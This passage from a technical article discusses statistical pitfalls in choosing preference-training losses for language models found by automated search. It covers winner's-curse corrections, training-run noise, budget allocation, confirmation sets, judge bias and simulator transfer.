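| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 |

The two largest corrections were on the benchmarks with only 50 tasks, fewer than MT-Bench has. But the correction for Retail was twelve times as large as the one for Telecom, even though both have the same numbers of tasks and models. Telecom had a clear winner, and its top score was so close to 100% that there was little room for noise.

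To test the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. They did this 200 times for each benchmark. Without the correction, the winner's score averaged 2.38 points too high across the benchmarks. With the correction, the average size of the error was 0.73 points.

These figures are average errors over many splits, and a single corrected score can be much further off. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The root-mean-square error in a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because subtracting an average can't remove the luck in a particular result.

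The same draws also indicate which candidates could be the best. For each model, Xu and colleagues report a range of ranks that includes at least 80% of its results. On SWE-bench Verified, both leaders had a range of 1 to 6. They then group models whose ranges overlap into tiers, which put 13 models in the top tier. Raising the 80% threshold to 99% increased this number to 29.

A model can be in the top tier even if its range of ranks excludes first place. Three top-tier models that tied for fifth had ranges starting at third. A developer deciding which losses to keep should look for ranges that include first place and use a confidence level above 80%.

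### Repeated splits of a shortlist

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for searches that reuse their questions. They designed it for prompts, but it could also work for a shortlist of losses. The search has to be over, and the evaluation needs questions that the search didn't use:

1. Freeze the shortlist and divide the new questions randomly into two halves.
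2. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, giving higher-scoring candidates more weight.
3. Score the candidates on the second half and calculate the weighted average.
4. Repeat this with different random halves, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.

To build the confidence interval, SIREN estimates how much each question influences the final result, both through the weights and through the scores on the second half. It then multiplies these influences by random numbers thousands of times to estimate how much the result would vary with different questions. This doesn't require running the search again.

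SIREN uses weights because picking a single winner makes the result jump when two candidates are nearly tied. In simulations with near-ties, nominal 95% intervals had 89.8% coverage when the method picked only the top scorer and 93.7% to 96.0% coverage when it used weights.

The weights also change what SIREN measures. A candidate with score x gets a weight proportional to exp(x/τ), where scores run from 0 to 1 and τ (tau) controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. The main experiments used τ = 1. With two prompts at that setting, one with 30% accuracy gets 52.5% of the weight and one with 20% accuracy gets 47.5%. On MT-Bench, the highest and lowest of the seven DiscoPOP losses differ by 0.078 points, or 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their weights would differ by less than 1%. SIREN would therefore report roughly the average quality of the shortlist, while a developer who plans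 to use only the winner needs to know the winner's quality.

A smaller τ would give the winner more weight, but if τ is much smaller than the noise in the scores, almost all the weight goes to a single candidate and the problem with near-ties returns. SIREN therefore only approximates how good the winner is. It measures the expected performance of a candidate drawn at random according to the weights.

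This affects how to read the main experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. They compared the reported scores with a reference value that used the same weights as SIREN. The top score on the full set of questions was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference on average, depending on the subject and the search method, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. Part of the top score's gap comes from the winner's curse, and part from real differences between the best prompt and the weighted average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and compare each method with its own target in an appendix.

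### Luck in training

These methods, like the usual error bar, cannot measure variation between training runs if the search trained only one model with each loss. A model that had a lucky training run keeps its advantage in every draw of questions.

White's Reality Check, the m-out-of-N bootstrap and SIREN estimate noise from the table of question scores, so they omit variation between training runs. The other methods take the standard error as an input, so they can include this variation, but only if the developer measures it by repeating some runs.

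Leaving out the variance between training runs can cause many false positives. Suppose 100 losses are exactly as good as DPO, and scores from different training runs with the same loss have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, as in the illustrative variance formula. The standard error of a comparison is then 0.19 instead of 0.13. A developer who uses 0.13 in Dunnett's test will declare that at least one loss beats DPO about 35% of the time, instead of 5%. One of the trained models may really be better than the DPO model, but its loss is no better than DPO.

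Ordinary confidence intervals are also too narrow if they leave out training variation. With the illustrative values, the standard error is 0.138 with training variation and 0.095 without it. An interval based on 0.095 covers the true score of an unselected loss only 82% of the time. For the highest-scoring of ten equally good losses, coverage falls to about 40%, and for the highest-scoring of 100 it is practically zero.

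If the search trained several models with each loss, a developer can resample the training runs as well as the questions. But a bootstrap with few runs underestimates the variance between runs, by a third on average when there are three runs per loss.

Too few repeats also make the standard error uncertain. The DiscoPOP paper has three near-repeats of DPO, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.089. If the standard error is estimated from these, a Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates that allows for this uncertainty requires a lead of 3.2 points over their average, more than a third of MT-Bench's scale. DBAQL led that average by 0.18 points. If Lu and colleagues had trained DPO ten times and found the same standard deviation, the required lead would have been 0.45 points.

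## Dividing the evaluation budget and confirming the winner on fresh questions

The methods in the previous section correct a score after the search has finished, but they can't replace measurements the developer never took. A developer can get more out of the same budget by planning the search differently, and can then test the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it.

### More candidates or more training runs

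Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 training runs, each scored on the 80 MT-Bench questions. The table uses the illustrative values from the variance formula and assumes the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. As before, the true lead is the winner's real advantage over the average candidate.

| Candidates | Training runs per loss | Reliability | True lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
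| 100 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.147 | 0.280 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.158 | 0.163 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.155 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.74 | 0.133 | 0.046 |

Testing 50 losses twice each finds a slightly better loss than testing 100 once each, and its score is much less inflated. The best split depends on how much the losses' true scores vary. If their standard deviation is 0.05, the best split is 25 losses with four runs each. If it is 0.2, the best split is 100 losses with one run each. A developer rarely knows the standard deviation in advance, but 50 losses with two runs each is within 7% of the best row in all three cases.

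A second run also shows how noisy the scores are. Fifty pairs of runs would give an estimate of the training noise to within about 10%, but the DiscoPOP paper has only three or four near-repeats of DPO, enough for a rough guess.

With more money, the developer could keep all 100 candidates and measure each one better. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, put the price of a verdict at one cent or less. If a verdict costs one cent and a GPU-hour costs $2 (an assumption), a training run of four GPU-hours costs $8 and its 160 verdicts cost $1.60. Leaving out the small cost of generating answers, the options compare as follows:

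| Extra measurement for all 100 losses | Extra cost | True lead of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.147 |
| 15 more verdicts per answer | $2,400 | 0.152 |
| 720 more questions | $1,440 | 0.173 |
| A second training run | $960 | 0.176 |

Extra verdicts are the least useful way to spend the budget because the judge's random variation is only about a tenth of the noise. The choice between adding more questions and adding more training runs is closer, and it would change if training cost more or varied less between seeds.

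### Successive halving

All these plans spend as much on the worst candidates as on the best. Successive halving, also called sequential halving, drops the weak candidates early. *BARS* describes the standard version, which works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds. The number of rounds is log₂ K, rounded up, where K is the number of candidates.
2. In each round, measure all the remaining candidates equally often.
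3. Keep the better half and start the next round.

*An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) credits the method to Karnin and reports that it has been proven almost optimal for finding the best candidate on a fixed budget. *BARS* (2026) also lists an older alternative, Successive Rejects, which drops only one candidate per round.

In a loss search, each new measurement should be a new training run, because regrading the same model can't correct for a lucky run. With 100 losses, the standard version has seven rounds. If the first round trains each loss once, every round takes about 100 runs, so the search needs about 700 runs, or 2,800 GPU-hours.

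A shorter plan gets much of the benefit. It trains every loss once, retrains the best 16 with two more seeds, and then scores all three models of the best four losses on 400 new two-turn questions:

| Stage | Losses | New training runs | Questions | New verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | the same 80 | 5,120 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 400 new | 9,600 |
| Total | | 132 | 480 | 30,720 |

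With the same illustrative values, the loss with the best three-run average after stage 2 has a true lead of about 0.19 points. Training all 100 losses three times would give about the same result but take 300 runs. If the developer divided 132 runs equally among the candidates, the true lead would be at most about 0.17. Stage 3 raises the true lead from about 0.19 to about 0.20.

In nearly three searches out of ten, the plan eliminates the truly best loss because it does not make the top 16 after its single run. This usually does little harm because other losses in the top 16 are almost as good. A loss far better than the rest would rarely be eliminated.

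A search that sends scores back to GPT-4 can use the same idea within each batch. For example, it could test 20 proposals, retrain the best four, and send GPT-4 the averaged scores. That would make it less likely that GPT-4 builds on a lucky result.

Some direct evidence comes from language models. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) used successive halving to choose among adapters, small add-ons that specialize a model for a task. The chosen adapters did about as well on held-out tests as those chosen by testing every adapter equally, and choosing them took substantially fewer evaluations. But the adapters were already trained, so the experiment had no training noise.

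### Adaptive evaluation with language-model judges

Successive halving belongs to the field of best-arm identification, named after the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts. Several recent papers apply methods from this field, or related ones, to language model evaluation.

*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) uses the pattern of scores across models and questions to predict how a model will do on questions it hasn't answered. It then combines these predictions with real answers so that the estimates stay unbiased. In tests with about 2,200 models, the method identified the best one 95% of the time with up to 46% fewer model calls than an established method.

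Saha and colleagues' algorithm chooses which answers the judge should grade again. It first has the judge grade every answer a few times to estimate how much the verdicts on each one vary. Each later verdict goes to the answer with the largest ratio of estimated variance to number of verdicts so far. Two answers with variances of 0.1 and 0.9 would get about 10 and 90 verdicts from a budget of 100. On a dataset of rated answers, the algorithm reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half as many verdicts.

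However, Saha and colleagues want an accurate score for every answer, while a loss search needs an accurate average. For an average, the number of verdicts should be proportional to the standard deviation, which gives a split of 25 and 75 in the example. Either way, allocating verdicts better can't help a loss search much.

Adaptive stopping can greatly reduce the number of trials when an evaluation repeats every question many times. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested a method that stops sampling a question once its estimate is precise enough. In an evaluation with 200 questions and ten repeats, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. The method doesn't help a search that runs each question only once, because there are no repeats to cut.

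These methods can also fail badly if their statistical assumptions are wrong. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) simulated two judges grading 100 answers. With a suitable statistical model, adaptive allocation matched the accuracy of equal allocation with 81% to 88% less budget. A second model could not represent one judge's grades for some answers, which were either very high or very low. With that model, adaptive allocation concentrated on those answers, and its 90% intervals contained the true value only 13% to 23% of the time.

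Another way to save money is to use a cheap judge for the early rounds and a better one later. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) tests this with four candidates and a better judge that costs 500 times as much as the cheap one. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) studies the related problem of dividing a budget among several judges that differ in price and reliability. In a loss search, a cheap judge could safely remove the broken candidates, but it shouldn't decide between close ones, because a good loss that it scored too low would never reach the better judge.

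### Why a fresh set gives an unbiased score

Once the search has produced a winner, the developer can freeze it and score it on a confirmation set of questions that never influenced the selection. The winner was chosen partly because noise raised its score on the selection set. Noise in the confirmation score had no influence on the choice, so it averages zero. An ordinary confidence interval for the trained model, computed on the confirmation set, is therefore valid no matter how many candidates the search tried.

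This works only if the developer chooses the candidate before seeing any scores from the confirmation set. If the developer uses those scores to choose, the confirmation set becomes a second selection set. Suppose the developer scores four equally good finalists on 80 new questions and reports the highest score. With the illustrative values, that score is about 0.10 points too high on average, not counting luck in training. With 400 questions, it is still 0.04 points too high.

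The same thing happens more gradually if a developer tests the winner, is disappointed, and tries the runner-up on the same questions. Adjusting β after seeing the result is also selection, and so is publishing only if the result is good. Lu and colleagues singled out DiscoPOP after seeing the held-out results, so those results can't be used to confirm it.

A developer with four finalists can avoid the problem by choosing one with the selection data and confirming only that one, or by scoring all four and widening the intervals. A Bonferroni correction for four candidates uses 2.50 standard errors instead of 1.96, a modest increase because there are only four. In the three-stage plan above, the developer uses the 400 new questions to choose among the finalists, so they can't also be used to confirm the winner. The winner's average score over all the data would still be about 0.08 points too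 high.

### New questions, new training runs, new judges and new tasks

A confirmation test can correct only the kinds of luck that it draws again. If a search trains 100 losses once each, with the illustrative values and a standard deviation of 0.1 for the true scores, the winner's score is 0.28 points too high. Each source of noise contributes to this in proportion to its variance. The table shows how much inflation remains if the developer replaces the original score with a new one:

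| What is new | Luck that remains | Remaining inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the same answers | Training, questions, answers | 0.25 |
| Answers to the same questions | Training, questions | 0.17 |
| Questions | Training | 0.15 |
| Training runs, with the same questions | Questions | 0.03 |
| Training runs and questions | None | 0 |

New questions alone remove less than half of the inflation, because the winning model probably had a lucky training run and still benefits from it on the new questions. This is fine for a developer who wants to release that particular model. A developer who wants to know whether the loss is good gains more from retraining with new seeds than from new questions, if T is as large as assumed. The average over the retrained models should exclude the original model.

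None of these tests can detect a systematic error in the judge, such as a bias toward long answers. A judge with that bias will still favor a loss that produces wordy models when the questions and training runs are new, and a larger test will only make that loss's advantage look more certain.

To check for such a preference, the developer can have a model from another company regrade the saved answers of the winner and DPO, which takes only 320 verdicts. If the winner's lead disappears, the first judge's preference probably created it, but a lead that survives may still come from a preference both judges share. A new benchmark graded by a similar judge has the same problem. Human graders may not share the preference, and mathematics or programming tests with automatic checks need no judge, although these tests measure only part of what makes a good assistant.

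Testing on a new task, such as summarization instead of chat, shows whether the loss works beyond the data used in the search. If the task requires new training, the result also doesn't depend on luck in the original training run. A good result is therefore strong evidence for the loss. A bad result doesn't prove that the original score was inflated, because the loss may really be better for chat and worse for summaries.

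### How many questions and training runs a confirmation needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true difference δ between two models. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance of the true differences between the two models across questions. σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's score across repeated answers to the same question, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. With one answer from each model, the part in parentheses is the variance of the paired differences, which is 1.44 under the assumed standard deviation of 1.2 points. The illustrative values split this into 0.28 for ω² and 0.58 each for σ_A² and σ_B², which include variation in both answers and verdicts.

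Training noise needs a separate calculation. If the developer trains both the finalist and DPO S times, training adds a variance of 2T/S to the difference between them. Even with unlimited questions, S must therefore be at least 7.85 × 2T/δ². With T = 0.01, the requirements are:

| True difference | Questions, one answer each | Questions, four answers each | Minimum training runs per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
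| 0.30 | 126 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.09 | 1,400 | 550 | 20 |
| 0.03 | 12,600 | 5,000 | 175 |

The second row corresponds to DBAQL's measured lead over DPO on MT-Bench, and the third to LRML's. Asking for four answers per question is useful when new questions are scarce, but it raises the total number of verdicts, from about 5,600 to 8,800 for a difference of 0.09.

The columns for questions leave out training noise, and the last column leaves out all other noise, so a real test needs more questions, more training runs, or both. To detect a difference of 0.09, a developer could train 25 models with each loss and score every model on 1,400 questions, or train 40 with each loss and use about 580 questions. The second plan takes 320 GPU-hours and 93,000 verdicts, compared with about 400 GPU-hours and 16,000 verdicts for the whole original search. To detect a difference of 0.03, training alone would take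 at least 1,400 GPU-hours.

With one training run per loss, a test can't reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.40 points, however many questions it has. But this assumes that T is 0.01, which is a guess. If T were 0.001, detecting a difference of 0.09 points would take at least two runs per loss, and detecting a difference of 0.03 would take at least 18. It would therefore be worthwhile to repeat DPO a few times to estimate T before planning the confirmation.

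With one finalist, the developer should train it and DPO equally often. With several finalists, DPO should get more runs because its error affects every comparison. The usual rule is to multiply the number of runs per finalist by the square root of the number of finalists, so with four finalists, DPO would get twice as many runs as each of them. Later searches can reuse the DPO models if they keep the same starting model, data and settings. With 40 DPO models already trained, a finalist would need at least 13 runs to detect a difference of 0.09, instead of 20.

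Smaller confirmation tests are still useful. One with five runs per loss can rule out a large improvement or a large drop in quality, and its interval shows how much uncertainty remains. If two losses are so similar that separating them would take 175 runs each, it hardly matters which one a developer uses.

### A 64-question audit

Hu and Tang measured how well a small confirmation set works in practice. In their prompt searches, they took the current instruction after 19 rounds and scored both it and the starting instruction on items that the search had never used for selection. They compared the resulting gain with the gain on 300 other held-out items. The table gives the results in percentage points of accuracy. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily:

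| Estimate of the gain | Average error, 16 selection items | Typical error, 16 selection items | Typical error, 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection set | +10.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Shrinkage, no new items | +0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| 16 new items | 0.0 | 10.7 | 12.3 |
| 64 new items | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 128 new items | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Scoring two instructions on 64 new items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a search with 16 selection items normally uses. For those searches, this audit removed the average overstatement and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the real gain averaged only 6.2 points, so an audit of this size often can't show whether a particular search produced any gain. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would require a few hundred items.

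With 256 selection items, the audit on 64 new items made the estimate less accurate. The search's own score was too high by only 1.8 points on average, and its typical error was 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the audit. An unbiased score from a small set can be less accurate than a slightly biased one from a large set. This is a reason to make the confirmation set at least as large as the selection set, which is practical because only the winner and the control need scoring.

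### The cost of splitting a small benchmark

If a benchmark has only 80 questions, setting some aside for confirmation makes the selection worse. With the illustrative values, using 40 questions for selection and 40 for confirmation reduces the true lead of the winner among 100 losses from 0.147 points to 0.129. The confirmation is also weak, because a test on 40 questions can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.53 points, even without training noise.

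Hu and Tang's results support this objection. With 16 items, their rule of choosing on one half and confirming on the other gained the larger model 7.6 points on TREC, while greedy acceptance gained it 14.0. The rule did worse than greedy acceptance in all eight pairs of runs.

The simplest approach is to use all 80 questions for selection and new ones for confirmation. Scoring the winner and DPO on 400 new two-turn questions takes 1,600 verdicts, a tenth of what the search used. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard provide hundreds of prompts, but these differ from MT-Bench's, so a disappointing result could be due to the change in question type.

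If new questions are unavailable and the list of candidates is fixed, the developer can repeatedly split the existing questions at random, selecting a winner on one half and confirming it on the other, so that every question contributes to both steps. Because different splits may have different winners, the overall result estimates how well the selection method does with half the questions, not how well one particular loss scores.

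Repeated splits can't remove the bias from a search that used all the questions to guide new proposals. If GPT-4 developed a loss from scores on all 80 questions, every half contains questions that influenced the loss. For this reason, the SIREN method of Zhang and colleagues requires a separate pool of questions for its splits.

### Searching in a simulator

A search can also use exact rewards instead of the judge, as Alfano and colleagues did with robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the main task, a four-legged robot that could already walk had to learn from 1,280 preference pairs to walk without using one leg.

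The search adjusted the parameters of a flexible loss function. At each step, it made 256 slightly altered versions, trained a robot with each, and measured each robot's average reward over 100 attempts. It then moved the parameters in the direction that the better versions had in common. One lucky score had little influence because every step used all 256 scores instead of only the highest.

For the final comparison, Alfano and colleagues trained 25 robots with each loss. When 30% of the preference labels were wrong, the best discovered loss earned a reward of 3,417 (standard error 82), compared with 1,519 (standard error 140) for DPO, a gap too large for luck to explain. A robot trained directly for the task earned about 3,900.

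Exact rewards do not remove training noise. With 25 robots trained per loss, DPO's standard error of 58 on the clean dataset implies that individual robots' scores had a standard deviation of about 290 points. Training that many robots per loss solves this problem, but is much more practical with simulated robots than with language models.

The new risk is that a loss may work only in the simulator. When Alfano and colleagues used their discovered losses to train language models, the most flexible ones performed poorly, although they had done best in the simulator. The others were essentially the same as an existing loss called CPO and performed like it. The researchers suspect that the flexible losses had overfitted to the robot task, where the data covered most situations. The search had also shaped these losses only within a narrow range of probabilities, and their curves were irregular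 outside it.

A general lesson did transfer. The discovered losses kept raising the preferred answer's probability even after it had become more probable than the rejected one. Alfano and colleagues used this to design TA-MPO by hand, a loss that starts by imitating the preferred answers and gradually switches to comparing the pairs. They tried three schedules for the switch. The table gives the robots' rewards and the language models' win rates on AlpacaEval, as judged by Llama 3.1 70B, with length-controlled win rates in parentheses.

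| Loss | Robot, clean data | Robot, mixed-quality data | Gemma 7B, first dataset (%) | Gemma 7B, second dataset (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 30.7 (31.0) | 37.9 (32.8) | 32.8 (29.5) |
| TA-MPO, steady switch | 3,577 | 2,730 | 31.5 (25.0) | 34.2 (30.0) | 39.6 (30.4) |
| TA-MPO, slow start | 3,625 | 3,088 | 27.8 (23.2) | 33.4 (29.6) | 36.6 (27.7) |
| TA-MPO, late switch | 3,352 | 2,256 | 35.4 (29.1) | 39.4 (33.8) | 41.6 (30.6) |

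The version with the late switch had a higher win rate than DPO in all three language-model tests, by 1.5 to 8.8 percentage points. After the length correction, it led by only about 1 point in two tests and trailed by 1.9 points in the third, so much of its advantage may come from longer answers. The standard errors of the win rates, about 1.7 points, are roughly what AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would produce on their own, so they leave out training noise. The late switch is also the best of three schedules on the same test.

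In the simulator, the slow start was the best of the three schedules and the late switch the worst on all four robot datasets that Alfano and colleagues used for the main comparison. The order was reversed in all three language-model tests. Three schedules are too few to prove that the simulator is misleading in general, but a developer who had trusted it here would have picked the worst schedule for language models. A simulator can still be useful for generating ideas or for finding losses that fail when labels are wrong, as long as the final comparison uses language models.

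### What to report about a discovered loss

Hu and Tang recommend that studies publish a held-out score and its standard error alongside the score used for selection. For a discovered preference loss, a report should include:

- the number of candidates that the search trained, including the failures, and every candidate's measured score, preferably for each question
- the number of training runs for each candidate and for DPO, with the score of every run
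- the rule that selected the winner, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the scores
- the judge's exact version and grading prompt, and the number of verdicts per answer
- the difference between the winner and DPO on a confirmation set, with a 95% interval that includes variation between training runs
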